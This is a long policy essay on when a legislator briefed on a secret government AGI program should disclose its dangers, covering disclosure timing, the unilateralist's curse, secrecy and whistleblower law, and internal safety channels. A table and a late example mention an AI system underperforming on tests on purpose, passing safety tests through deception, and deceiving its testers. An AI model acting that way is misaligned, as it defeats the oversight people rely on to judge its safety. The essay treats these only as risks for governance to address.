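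When a developer refuses to fix a security flaw, Project Zero publishes the details. The team argues that this helps attackers little in the short term, because anyone able to use the details could find other flaws. That argument does not apply to a new training method for AGI, because a rival may have no substitute for it. A legislator should therefore threaten to reveal the danger and the officials' refusal to deal with it, but not the method.

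Project Zero can also repeat its threat thousands of times, so developers know it will follow through. A legislator will probably make such a threat only once, and officials may think it is a bluff.

### The Kennedy files and the UFO bill

Congress has sometimes put the timing of disclosure into law. The *President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection Act of 1992* set a presumption that the government would release every record immediately. An independent board of five private citizens could approve a delay only on "clear and convincing evidence" of a listed harm, such as exposing an agent or a current intelligence method. For most of those harms, the damage also had to outweigh the public interest. For each postponed item, the board had to recommend a date or event after which the public could see it.

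The law also set a final deadline of 25 years, which fell in October 2017, but it let the president extend the delay by certifying that release would cause sufficiently grave harm. Officials released batches of records in 2017–18, 2021, 2022 and 2023, according to Good Morning America's *Government releases thousands of declassified pages related to JFK assassination*. President Biden replaced the law's release process with what his administration called transparency plans. Most of the remaining text came out only in March 2025, more than seven years after the deadline. The Mary Ferrell Foundation, which had sued for the records, found in *State of the JFK Releases 2026* (2026) that a handful of documents still had blacked-out passages in April 2026.

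Much of what officials had withheld was the names of agents, operations and foreign governments. In one passage, kept secret for 64 years, a White House aide complained to Kennedy about how many embassy staff were really CIA officers. The foundation found no "smoking gun" about the assassination.

If officials promise to declassify an AGI program's safety record in six months, the legislator should ask who can extend the date and what that person would have to prove. The 1992 law put the burden of proof on those who wanted delay, which is a good rule, but the executive branch could still overrule the board on executive branch records.

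The *Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena Disclosure Act of 2025* (2025), a bill on UFOs, copies much of this law. The version in the Congressional Record would create a nine-member board to write a "Controlled Disclosure Campaign Plan". The plan would set benchmarks for reviewing and declassifying records, and give "the exact time or specified occurrence" after which the public could see each postponed item. Officials who wanted to keep a record secret longer would have to publish an unclassified reason.

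The bill has not become law. Negotiators removed the review board from a 2023 version that had passed the Senate, according to UAP Watch. Aliens' *House Passes UFO Disclosure Bill by Four Votes* (2026), from a website about UFOs, reported in late November that the House had passed the latest version but the Senate had not debated it. Whether it became law depended on negotiations over the annual defence bill. The scheme for staged release is useful whatever anyone thinks of UFOs, but nobody has tested it.

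### Dates or events?

For AGI, an event can be a better trigger than a date because nobody knows how fast a program will progress. Kokotajlo proposed a trigger based on benchmark scores in his AI Futures Project essay. Event and date triggers have different weaknesses.

| Trigger | Main advantage | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar date | Nobody can dispute that it has arrived | The program may become dangerous sooner |
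| A capability threshold, such as a score on a hacking test | It follows the system's actual power | Officials can postpone the test, or the system can underperform on purpose |
| A failed safety test | It is direct evidence of a problem | Officials can redefine failure, and a deceptive system may pass |
| A plan to let the system run its own research | It comes before a possible burst of progress | Staff may hand over the work gradually, without a formal plan |

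The plan to let the system run its own research is probably the most useful of the three events. Once the system is improving itself, the program could change more between two briefings than it previously did in a year. Someone also has to assign computers and approve access, so there should be records the legislator can ask for. Because the handover may be gradual, the legislator could set a limit in advance on the share of the program's experiments that the system designs and runs without a person's approval, and ask for the current share at every briefing.

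An event works as a trigger only if the legislator hears about it. It is safer to set a date as well and act on whichever comes first: "I will decide on 1 March, or sooner if officials approve the system to direct its own research." A cancelled briefing or a refusal to hand over test results should also bring the decision forward, because otherwise officials could postpone the warning by withholding the news.

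The legislator should write down early what would trigger a warning, because once a trigger is met it is easy to find reasons to wait another month. The triggers should usually stay secret. If the legislator announces in January that a certain test score would justify a warning, and then issues one in March, people will know that the system reached that score.

The best time to warn also depends on decisions made outside the program. A warning a week before Congress votes on the program's funding lets people demand a particular result, but after the vote they may have to wait a year for another chance. The legislator may also lose an election or a committee seat while waiting, and with it the access needed to learn more about the program.

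### Are delays of months affordable?

Recent evidence suggests that AI can change a lot in a few months. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that within one year language models had gone from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed for years. Cryptography Engineering (2026) reported measurable progress in five months on problems its author had set the models. Saarinen estimated that AI had made writing experimental cryptographic software about five times faster. Just over three months after the Mythos Preview announcement, Moonshot said that its Kimi K3 model nearly equalled Fable.

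Most of these examples come from cryptography, where computers can often check the answers, so progress there may be unusually fast. The Cryptography Engineering author also found that models could still abruptly stop being helpful. But he thought they were getting steadily further before this happened, and a program close to AGI would by definition have few such gaps left.

People check results much more slowly than models produce them. Anthropic's model took about a week to develop an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Finding out whether an AGI is misaligned is harder than checking an attack on a cipher, so the worked example is optimistic in assuming that waiting a month reveals the truth. The rows for partly reliable learning are more realistic.

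The sooner a warning would come too late, the more of its benefit is likely to be lost by waiting. If the chance of that moment arriving is the same each day, given that it has not arrived yet, the expected share of the benefit lost by waiting for a time t is 1 − exp(−t/T), where T is the average time until it is too late.

| Average time until a warning is too late | Lost by waiting 1 month | Lost by waiting 3 months | Lost by waiting 6 months |
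|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8% | 22% | 39% |
| 6 months | 15% | 39% | 63% |
| 3 months | 28% | 63% | 86% |

With the original payoffs and learning that is 80% reliable, waiting is worthwhile only if the loss stays below 55%. A one-month wait meets this condition in every row. A three-month wait does not meet it if the average is three months, and a six-month wait meets it only if the average is a year.

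Nobody can measure that average for a secret program. If the program already has a system close to AGI, three to six months seems a reasonable guess, given how much models have changed over similar periods. The legislator could then usually wait a few weeks for answers from independent experts, but would need a strong reason to wait three months, and waiting six would probably be a mistake. If silence risks far more permanent harm than disclosure does, even a few weeks may be too long.

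If the program is still building its data center and has no powerful system to test, a delay of several months does much less harm. The legislator could spend that time demanding outside reviewers and limits on the system's use, then revisit the decision when the first large training run starts.

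## Should one legislator decide alone?

Several members usually hear the same briefing, and any of them could decide to speak. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this is a problem even when everyone is honest and wants only the common good. The member who thinks most highly of disclosure is the one who discloses, and the highest opinion in a group is usually too high. The paper called this the unilateralist's curse, by analogy with the winner's curse at auctions, where the winner tends to overpay because the top bidder is whoever most overestimated the item's value.

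One of their examples is Joseph Rotblat, who later analysed the ash from the Bravo test. In 1939 he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Other physicists may have had the same idea and kept quiet, but their silence could not keep it secret once one physicist talked.

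### Fifteen members and one secret

Suppose that disclosure would do harm, with a true value of −1 compared with silence. Each member estimates this value with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of 1. A member favours release if their estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than +1. This happens about 16% of the time.

Eight congressional leaders, known as the Gang of Eight, hear about the most closely held covert operations. If eight members know the secret and each independently has a 16% chance of wrongly favouring release, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.84^8, or about 75%. With fifteen members, it is 93%. But if the fifteen decided by majority vote, at least eight would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 0.1%.

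Requiring everyone to agree before anyone discloses creates the opposite error, because one mistaken objection can block a disclosure worth making. If the true value of disclosure is +1, each member has a 16% chance of wrongly opposing it.

| Rule for fifteen members | Chance of release if disclosure is harmful (−1) | Chance of release if disclosure is good (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member can release | 93% | Nearly 100% |
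| One member, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| A majority decides | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Any one member can block release | Nearly 0% | 7% |

Bostrom and colleagues treat the veto as the same curse in reverse. Whether it is worse to issue a bad warning or block a good one depends on the stakes. If the program could end in permanent loss of control, blocking a good warning 93% of the time is a terrible result, even though each member who objected was only being careful.

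### When everyone hears the same briefing

The majority does so well in the table because its members' errors are independent and tend to cancel out. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, explain why real groups often do worse. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, adding more jurors doesn't help, because they all see the same hair. The majority of a jury of any size can be no more reliable than the evidence its members share.

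A vote improves less on one person's judgment the more the members depend on the same briefing. Suppose that half of the variance in each member's error comes from the briefing, which all fifteen heard, and half from the member's own judgment. The chance that at least one member wrongly favours a harmful disclosure falls from 93% to about 61%, because the members disagree less. But the chance that a majority gets it wrong rises from 0.1% to about 9%, and adding members could not bring it below 8%.

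Those figures still depend on the briefing being equally likely to err in either direction. Officials who want to keep a program secret have a reason to make it look safer than it is, or to make the rival look closer. Suppose they do this well enough to lower every member's estimate by 2, and that the members' own errors are independent. A disclosure worth +1 now looks like −1 to the average member. The majority supports this good disclosure only 0.1% of the time, but at least one member supports it 93% of the time. A lone dissenter was the main danger in the first example, but here the good disclosure is very unlikely to happen unless a dissenter can act alone.

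Officials can bias a briefing without lying outright. Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, was one of the few members briefed on the NSA's warrantless wiretapping program under George W. Bush. By her account in Balkinization (2008), the administration assured the group that the program complied with the law and that senior Justice Department officials reviewed it every 45 to 60 days. It did not occur to her that the program might violate the main surveillance statute. After the New York Times revealed the program in December 2005, she was free to consult experts, and one call to a former CIA general counsel gave her the first hint that something was wrong. She later compared such briefings to a game of "20 questions", in which a member has to ask exactly the right question, according to POGO's *Congress Must Strengthen National Security Oversight*.

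### Talking to colleagues

The most straightforward remedy Bostrom and colleagues propose is for the people who could act to share their evidence and reasoning before any of them does. For example, if two members with independent errors average their estimates, their chance of wrongly favouring a harmful disclosure falls from 16% to 8%. With four members, it falls to about 2%.

Secrecy rules can forbid a legislator from consulting others. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote a letter by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney on the day he was briefed about the NSA's wiretapping program. He said he was "neither a technician, nor an attorney" and that, because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt unable to evaluate the program fully, "much less endorse" it (Media Matters (2006)). Talking Points Memo reported that he could not discuss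 it even with other senators on his committee. The Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, disputed this, saying that Rockefeller could have raised his concerns with Roberts or with other members who knew (The Washington Times (2005)).

If Roberts was right, Rockefeller missed a chance to test his judgment. A legislator who learns of an AGI program should ask at the first briefing who else knows and get written permission to talk to them. Officials would struggle to justify refusing, since those colleagues already know the secret.

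Discussion works best when members have learned different things, such as when one sits on the armed services committee and has seen the program's computing contracts. It won't always produce agreement, and it won't correct a biased briefing if everyone heard the same one.

### What colleagues' silence means

A member who can't talk to anyone can still correct for the curse by setting a higher bar for disclosure. They should ask what the disclosure is probably worth, given that nobody else who could make it has chosen to. Bostrom and colleagues work this out for a case in which the true values of such decisions and the errors in estimating them are both spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, that person should act on any estimate above zero. With two people the bar rises to 0.54, and with four it rises to 1. The same calculation gives about 1.7 for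 fifteen.

If all fifteen members use that bar, a harmful disclosure worth −1 happens 5% of the time instead of 93%, and a good one worth +1 still happens 98% of the time. That is close to what a vote achieves, without any communication among the members. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore argues that the curse does not afflict everyone who acts alone, because people who reason well about it can escape it.

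However, this works only if the others would have spoken had they favoured disclosure. Suppose disclosure is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and that a colleague always speaks when in favour. That colleague's silence should lower the chance that disclosure is good from 50% to 16%. If colleagues who favour disclosure instead speak only 10% of the time, because they fear losing their committee seats, the silence of fourteen of them lowers the chance only to 27%. Their combined silence is therefore weaker evidence against disclosure than the silence of one colleague who always speaks when in favour.

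Members may also be silent because the others are. *Rational Groupthink* (2014) analyses people who keep receiving private evidence and can see each other's actions but not each other's evidence. When the evidence has normally distributed errors, a group of any size eventually makes more mistakes than four people who share everything they know. Each person sees that the others haven't changed course, takes this as a reason not to change either, and so hides any private doubts from the rest.

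The wiretapping program suggests that silence in Congress is weak evidence that members agree with keeping a program secret. The administration briefed some members over about four years, and none of them revealed it. Rockefeller's letter shows that at least one of them had serious doubts, though the others may have thought secrecy was best.

### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people can "comply in action, defy in thought", keeping their own opinion but letting the group decide what to do. The group can decide through an existing institution, such as the committee procedure for releasing classified facts, or by a vote among everyone able to act. If they can't communicate, each person can imagine how such a vote would go and follow the result.

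For a legislator, an actual committee vote is the best of these when it is available. An imagined vote is a poor substitute if members have never discussed the secret, because people tend to assume that others agree with them. It is also unclear who should have a vote, as in the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against him, but Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a wider electorate, including outsiders, might have backed him.

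Widening the vote to the public is also difficult because a legislator who believes the public would vote for disclosure can't test that belief, just as officials keeping a deep secret can't test theirs.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that history favours people who acted without permission. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from mavericks, but say people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that if other pressures already make people too reluctant to act, the curse may bring how often they act closer to the right level. Such reluctance seems likely in Congress, where members who leak risk their access and reputation and those who keep quiet usually risk nothing. The argument is less convincing as a defence of publishing technical details, because a single mistake could do permanent damage.

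### Can legislators judge the technical danger?

Few members could tell from a briefing whether a safety test was any good, or whether a training method would be new to a rival. Members can better judge how voters, colleagues and foreign governments would react. A decision to disclose requires both technical and political judgment, and a member who is confident about the politics can easily overlook how little they understand the technical questions.

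Using ordinary AI products doesn't solve this. According to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), both chambers have cleared staff to use Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work. As of August, the House had also cleared Claude, but the Senate had not. Senate offices therefore could not officially use the model family whose hacking ability had alarmed banks and regulators in China. Staff mostly use the chatbots for speeches, letters and research. One House aide pasted Claude's answer, including its time stamp, into the public summary of an amendment to the defence bill.

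A member also could not safely ask a commercial chatbot about a classified briefing. The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* reports that committee aides who handle classified material work under strict protocols. Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee declined, for security reasons, to discuss their chatbot rules.

Cleared technical staff would help much more. An engineer could ask for the original test logs instead of a summary, notice that the testers had used an older version of the model, or point out that a rival's published work already contains the method officials want to protect. Suppose that, in the earlier example, such an aide halves the standard deviation of each member's error. The chance that a given member wrongly favours a harmful disclosure then falls from 16% to 2%, and the chance that at least one of fifteen does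 falls from 93% to 29%.

That second figure holds only if each member has a separate adviser. If all fifteen rely on one aide, they will share that aide's mistakes. R Street Institute (2018) complained that members of the House Intelligence Committee, unlike their Senate counterparts, had no staff member whom they had hired and who answered to them personally. Anne Tindall of Protect Democracy later urged the House to fix this, and to consider letting every member of Congress have one personal aide with a top-level clearance. POGO adds that committee staff largely reflect the interests of the chair or the senior minority member, which is a serious drawback if the chair supports the program.

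Restricted briefings can exclude even those aides. In Point of Order (2011), the law professor Kathleen Clark proposed that committee leaders who receive such briefings should be able to share the facts with cleared committee staff when they need expert advice. This seems close to essential for an AGI program. A senator who has to judge a safety case alone, from memory, is worse off than Rockefeller was, because a good lawyer could at least have explained the surveillance statute to him in an hour.

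### When the group is part of the problem

The case for acting alone is strongest when the group can't or won't judge the program honestly. In February 2006, after the wiretapping had become public, Senator Rockefeller wanted the Senate Intelligence Committee to vote on investigating it. Roberts, the committee's chairman, used a procedural manoeuvre to prevent the vote, according to Rockefeller's office. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Roberts put the matter off until 7 March and said the committee might still vote for an inquiry if it could not agree with the administration on the committee's oversight role. Rockefeller warned of a "slide into irrelevance". If the chairman can stop the committee from deciding, a legislator who promises to respect its decision has in effect given the chairman a veto.

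Members can also become complicit. Those who approved an AGI program's budget, or sat through years of briefings without objecting, would look bad if the public learned that the program was dangerous. Officials may also use the briefings to claim that Congress approved the program. Bush and his advisers suggested that Congress had fully vetted the wiretapping, but some of the Democrats they had briefed said they had never approved it (Shrader, in *Democrats say briefings on domestic wiretapping weren’t approvals*). A legislator with doubts should therefore put them in writing at once, as Rockefeller did, so that nobody can later treat the legislator's silence as consent.

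But anyone who loses an argument is tempted to conclude that the other side is corrupt. Disagreement from fourteen colleagues is not evidence of capture, and may mean that the legislator is mistaken. Better evidence of capture would be a specific false statement in a briefing, a chairman who refuses to allow a vote, or colleagues who won't look at the original test records. Each suggests that something has pushed the whole group in the same direction, which is when a majority is least reliable.

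Even then, the legislator's estimate may be wrong, so any action they take alone should do limited damage if it is a mistake. Telling the public that the committee's chairman has blocked a vote on the safety of a secret AI program might cause alarm and prompt a rival to investigate. Publishing the training method could do far more harm, and the committee's capture is not evidence that the legislator has judged that method correctly.

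## What must be true before going public is justified?

A legislator who decides that colleagues can't or won't judge an AGI program honestly still needs a standard for judging it without them. Several existing tests weigh the public interest in a secret against the harm of releasing it. They were written mainly for officials, employees and courts, so a legislator can borrow from them but can't simply apply one.

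### The rules in Washington

The president sets almost all American secrecy rules, with nuclear weapons information as the main exception, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. The current rules are in Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). ISOO, the office that oversees classification, confirmed in August that this order still applied (*Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, 2026), and Trump had not replaced it by late November.

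The US executive order on classification lets officials classify a fact if they can describe the damage to national security that its release could reasonably be expected to cause. An AGI program would easily qualify, because the permitted subjects include technology and the capabilities of systems. Officials must presume that a fact needs protection as long as it qualifies, but they should declassify it in "exceptional cases" where the public interest outweighs that need. The head of the agency or a senior official makes this judgment, so the person running the AGI program might decide whether the public should hear about it. The order gives nobody a right to challenge the decision in court, and the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) points out that the order never defines "public interest".

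The order also forbids officials from keeping information classified to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to avoid embarrassment. This rule depends on motive, so hiding a failed safety test breaks it if officials are protecting their reputations, but not if they are hiding the test because a rival could exploit the flaw. The rule doesn't help against a program that is dangerous but lawful and competently run.

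Anyone who lawfully holds a secret may challenge its classification, and the order protects challengers from retribution. Appeals go to a panel of senior officials, and ISOO reported that the panel had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August. That backlog makes appeals far too slow for a program months away from AGI.

Congress has given its committees a more useful test. The Senate Intelligence Committee can vote to release classified information if it finds that disclosure would serve the public interest. It must first consult the party leaders and notify the president, who has five days to object in writing. If he objects, the full Senate considers the matter in closed session. The House has a similar rule. In February 2018 Trump let the House committee release a Republican memo criticising FBI surveillance of a former campaign adviser, then blocked the Democrats' reply, which came out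 about two weeks later with redactions. The procedure can therefore work within days, at least when the president supports disclosure.

### The Tshwane Principles and Canada's secrets law

The *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), usually called the Tshwane Principles, require officials who want to withhold a fact to show that its release poses "a real and identifiable risk of significant harm", that the harm outweighs the public interest in disclosure, and that no less restrictive measure would prevent it. Officials must give specific reasons, and a minister's certificate is not enough. The principles are not binding. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Understanding the Tshwane Principles* describes them as guidelines for people who draft, revise or implement secrecy laws.

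The Tshwane Principles say governments should almost never keep certain facts secret, including the existence of every security agency and the overall size of its budget. They also say the public should always know whether a state has or is acquiring weapons of mass destruction, although the government may withhold details of how the weapons are made and what they can do. This rule wasn't written with AGI in mind, and AGI also has many peaceful uses. But if a system could kill as many people as a nuclear arsenal, the same reasoning supports announcing the program while keeping secret how it works.

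They wrote a separate test for public employees who disclose secrets. An employee may reveal a danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken the law, and doesn't have to prove that the danger is real. Before going public, the employee should normally have told managers or an oversight body and received no adequate response. The employee must reveal only what is reasonably necessary and must reasonably believe that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the harm.

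Section 15 of the Government of Canada's *Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act* (2019) sets a much stricter test. A person accused of disclosing certain secrets can avoid conviction by proving that they acted in the public interest. They must first show that they were trying to expose a crime by someone working for the government. The judge then weighs the disclosure's benefits against its harm, considering seven factors that include the seriousness of the crime, the alternatives available and how much the person revealed.

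The accused must also have taken the concern to the head of their department and, if nobody replied within a reasonable time, to an independent review agency. The law waives this requirement when disclosure was necessary to prevent death or grievous bodily harm, but the disclosure must still concern a crime. A Canadian official who exposed a lawful program that might kill millions of people would therefore have no defence under section 15.

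| Test | What somebody must show | Who must show it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| US classification order | An exceptional case in which the public interest outweighs the damage | In practice, whoever wants release | Agency head or senior official |
| Congressional committee rules | Release would serve the public interest | Members who want release, by winning a vote | The committee, or the full chamber if the president objects |
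| Tshwane test for keeping a secret | A real risk of significant harm that outweighs the public interest | The government | Independent overseers and courts |
| Tshwane test for employees who go public | Reasonable grounds, earlier attempts to report, and limited disclosure | The employee, without having to prove the wrongdoing | A court or tribunal |
| Canada's section 15 | A suspected crime, and a public interest that outweighs the harm | The accused | A judge |

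### What changes for an elected legislator

Members of the U.S. Congress can largely decide for themselves whether to speak during a debate or hearing, because the Constitution prevents their prosecution for what they say there. They therefore have to apply the test honestly without expecting a judge to check it.

Canada does the opposite. Members of Parliament who join its national security committee cannot claim parliamentary privilege if they disclose what they learn there, even in a parliamentary speech (BLG (2026)). They could face up to 14 years in prison, according to Narcity's *Court affirms law curbing spy watchdog members*. Ryan Alford, a law professor, challenged the rule for eight years and lost eight to one at the Supreme Court of Canada in *Alford v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026).

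Under the Tshwane Principles, a legislature should be able to publish any secret through its own procedures, but committee members who bypass those procedures should face penalties unless the rules on public interest disclosure protect them. A legislator who wins a vote to publish would therefore have more support under the Principles than one who acts alone.

Whether the program is legal should matter less to a legislator than to a Canadian judge. Part of a legislator's job is to decide whether lawful things should stay lawful, and Congress may never have considered whether the government should build AGI. But a legislator also has powers that an employee lacks, including a vote on the program's funding, and should try them before going public.

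Somebody also has to bear the burden of proof. A court can settle a doubtful case by ruling against the side that failed to prove its point, but a legislator deciding alone has to argue both sides, mostly with evidence from the program's own officials. One fair division would make officials justify hiding the program's existence and its dangers, and make the legislator justify revealing any technical detail. Officials would have to describe the harm disclosure would cause, not just say "national security", much as the Kennedy assassination records law required clear and convincing evidence for each delay in releasing a record.

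### Delmas, Boot and Walzer

Philosophers have mostly written about officials who leak. In "The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing" (2015), Candice Delmas compares leaking to vigilantism, because the leaker takes over a decision that belongs to someone else. She thinks a leak can still be justified if the leaker acts with restraint and reveals something the public ought to know and debate.

Eric Boot, in *The Ethics of Whistleblowing* (2019), also thinks leaking state secrets is ordinarily wrong, partly because officials have promised to keep them. But he thinks a leak may be right if it exposes grave government wrongdoing and the leaker has tried less harmful channels and takes care to limit the damage.

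Delmas's account could justify disclosing a lawful AGI program that voters ought to debate, but Boot's would do so only if taking the program's risks is itself grave wrongdoing. Boot's restriction makes sense for an employee, who shouldn't be able to overrule elected leaders just because those leaders have chosen a bad policy, but it makes less sense for a legislator, whom voters elected to judge policy. Delmas's worry about vigilantism still applies to a legislator who ignores a committee that has considered the evidence fairly.

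Michael Walzer is more doubtful that anyone can settle the matter beforehand. In "Just and Unjust Leaks" (2018) he argues that people who reveal secrets take a moral risk, and that only their fellow citizens can judge them, after the fact. With AGI, citizens may never be able to make that judgment, because if a warning leads Congress to stop the program, nobody will learn whether the system would have caused a disaster. A legislator's decision to stay silent might also go unjudged, since a disaster could leave no survivors.

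### A small chance of an enormous loss

All of these tests are hard to apply when the danger is serious but unlikely. American law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) observes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that such a danger may be hard to prove for AI, because experts disagree about how likely the harm is and when it might come. She discusses a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

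Anyone deciding whether to go public has to consider every catastrophe that disclosure might affect. Suppose the program has a 2% chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth. A warning has a 25% chance of persuading the government to halve that risk, which would save 20 million lives on average. It also has a 10% chance of prompting a rival to start a similar program with its own 2% risk, which would cause 16 million deaths on average. Overall, the warning saves an average of four million lives. If the chance of prompting the rival is 15% instead, the warning causes four million more deaths than it prevents.

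In these invented figures, the same possible loss appears on both sides of the calculation, so the decision depends on how much a warning would change each risk, not on the size of the loss. Those changes are very hard to estimate, and a legislator who multiplies any imaginable danger by eight billion lives could justify revealing almost anything. A reasonable minimum for going public is some evidence from the program, such as a failed test, and a plausible account of how the program could lead to disaster.

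Other industries already make developers prove that disasters are unlikely enough. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of American nuclear regulators, who expect a reactor design to have less than one large core meltdown in 10,000 years. She wants an AGI program to present a safety case before each major step. The legislator could check whether one exists without much technical knowledge. However, she accepts that it may become possible to build a very advanced system before anyone can write a watertight safety case for it. If a missing safety case were enough to justify going public, it would probably justify exposing every AGI program. The evidence is stronger if the managers of a program without a safety case also refuse to pause.

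Officials might agree that the risk is 2% but say it's worth taking to beat a rival. The dispute would then be about how much danger a government may impose on its citizens, and engineers have no special authority on that. The case for telling voters seems stronger here than in a disagreement over test results, because voters would need to know only the estimate and the reason for accepting it.

### How much to reveal, and what it would achieve

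Canadian judges ask whether a person revealed more than was reasonably necessary to expose the crime. When there is no crime, the legislator has to decide what the disclosure is for. If voters are to decide whether the program should exist at all, they need to know that it exists and what might go wrong. If the aim is for Congress to delay one training run, the legislator might need only to persuade members who already have access. A legislator who writes down the decision the disclosure is meant to make possible has a reason to cut anything that decision doesn't require.

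The classification order helps somewhat because it directs officials, when practicable, to put secrets in a separate addendum if the secrets are only a small part of a document. A legislator can ask for the program's safety record with any secrets in an addendum. If officials refuse, the legislator can ask which parts of the main text they consider secret.

The legal tests barely cover whether a disclosure will work. Canada's judges consider the public interest a person *intended* to serve. That is fair to a defendant, who shouldn't go to prison because newspapers ignored the story, but a legislator deciding whether to speak should also ask what will probably follow. Disclosure could worsen a race between states even if the public ignores the warning. A warning is easier to justify if there is a vote to win, a hearing to demand or a training run that somebody could still stop. Voters might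 still be owed a warning that has little chance of success, but it should contain less that could help a rival.

### Steps short of publicity

According to the Canadian law, the Tshwane Principles and Boot, people should try other channels before going public. A legislator's easiest option is to get more members briefed, especially those on committees that oversee the program's money or computers. Officials will find several members harder to ignore than one.

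The legislator can also find out whether the program's own staff can stop it. Drawing on expert interviews, Hastings-Woodhouse suggested how a government AGI project should handle bad news. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up computing by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Urgent reports would go to the president through something like CRITIC, a system created in 1959 for intelligence emergencies. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

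Under her plan, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, as any worker at a Toyota factory can stop the production line. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, partly because a saboteur could pretend to be worried about safety. Staff could take disagreements to a panel required to try to resolve them, and could have a representative speak for them to keep their names secret. A civilian board of technical experts would have to approve each new stage by a supermajority. Congress would need to give the board its legal authority, so a legislator could propose the board without telling the public anything about the program.

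The plan depends on managers respecting it. She reports that fear of retaliation has often discouraged government employees from using such channels, and that it is unclear whether whistleblower law covers them. The legislator should therefore ask to speak to safety staff without their managers present. If nobody has ever paused a training run or filed a dissent, the program may be very safe, or staff may be afraid to do either.

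Cleared outside experts would provide a better check. The access AI companies gave evaluators in autumn 2026 is a possible model. Anthropic let six METR staff inside and can require narrow redactions in their reports, but it can't veto the reports. OpenAI's four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) can publish their findings, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. These arrangements show that developers can let a few outsiders examine unreleased systems without making company secrets public.

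A secret program could do the same with six people with clearances, which weakens the objection that every reviewer is a leak risk. The committee should receive the reviewers' full report before officials edit it for publication. The Tshwane Principles suggest letting agencies comment on an oversight body's report, but leaving the final decision on what to publish to the oversight body.

If the committee won't act, the legislator can ask for a closed session of the whole House or Senate. That would reveal the program to hundreds of people, some of whom might leak it. But members could question the legislator and the officials directly, then vote on what to do.

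Congress can also use the classified annex to a spending bill to attach conditions to the program's money, such as forbidding a new training run until the outside experts have reported. But officials may find ways around such conditions. In 2003 Congress cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge collections of personal data. *National Journal* reported in 2006 that major parts of it had continued under other names, partly because a classified annex allowed some of the work.

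Finally, the legislator could urge the administration to speak privately to allies or the rival government. An ally with good AI testers could examine the evidence independently. A rival might agree to limits more readily if neither government had to defend them in public. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb before using it, in the hope of preventing an arms race. Both refused, and they agreed to have his activities investigated. The administration could also refuse the legislator, who still shouldn't contact the rival alone, since passing secrets to a foreign government could be a serious crime.

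The table lists suggested criteria for deciding when each step has failed. The last column matters because a legislator already convinced of the danger may treat any disappointing answer as obstruction.

| Step | Sign that it has failed | What doesn't count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Brief more members | Officials refuse a written request without a specific reason | The new members disagree with the legislator |
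| Use the program's own safety channels | Managers overrule a pause without answering the concern, or start a new stage without a safety case | A qualified panel rejects the concern and explains why |
| Bring in cleared experts | Officials deny clearances, withhold original test records or alter the findings | The experts think the danger is smaller than the legislator feared |
| Seek a committee vote or closed session | Leaders won't schedule it by an agreed date | Members hear the evidence and vote against disclosure |
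| Attach conditions to funding | Officials ignore the conditions or move the work to another budget | Members negotiate over the wording while the program is paused |
| Approach other governments privately | The administration refuses to try, or talks end and the program continues unchanged | The rival rejects the first proposal |

A company may refuse to answer a legislator's questions for reasons that have little to do with the program. On 20 November, Trump ordered federal contractors to consult the White House about inquiries from Congress and to withhold communications it considers privileged (NPR's *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026)). Those that disobey could lose their contracts. His counsel had already told agencies to get approval before agreeing to testify. A refusal by a company that supplies the AGI program's computers is therefore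 weak evidence of a cover-up, because tens of thousands of other contractors are under the same order. It still blocks one way of checking the program, so the legislator would need to press harder for original records or outside experts.

Trying these steps one after another could take a year. A legislator can ask for briefings, experts and a committee vote in the same week and set one deadline for all of them. If members have heard the outside experts and voted against disclosure, the legislator needs strong new evidence to go public anyway. If officials have blocked the experts and the chairman has prevented a vote, the legislator can much more easily argue that going public is necessary.

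The Tshwane Principles allow an employee to skip the internal steps when there is a serious and imminent risk to life. Someone who fears AGI could claim such a risk on almost any day of the program. The legislator should therefore reserve this exception for a particular event that will happen before anyone inside government can act, and not use it because of a general feeling that time is running out. For example, the exception would apply if a system had just deceived its testers and there was an order to connect it to outside networks the next morning.

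## How would the weighing go in a concrete case?

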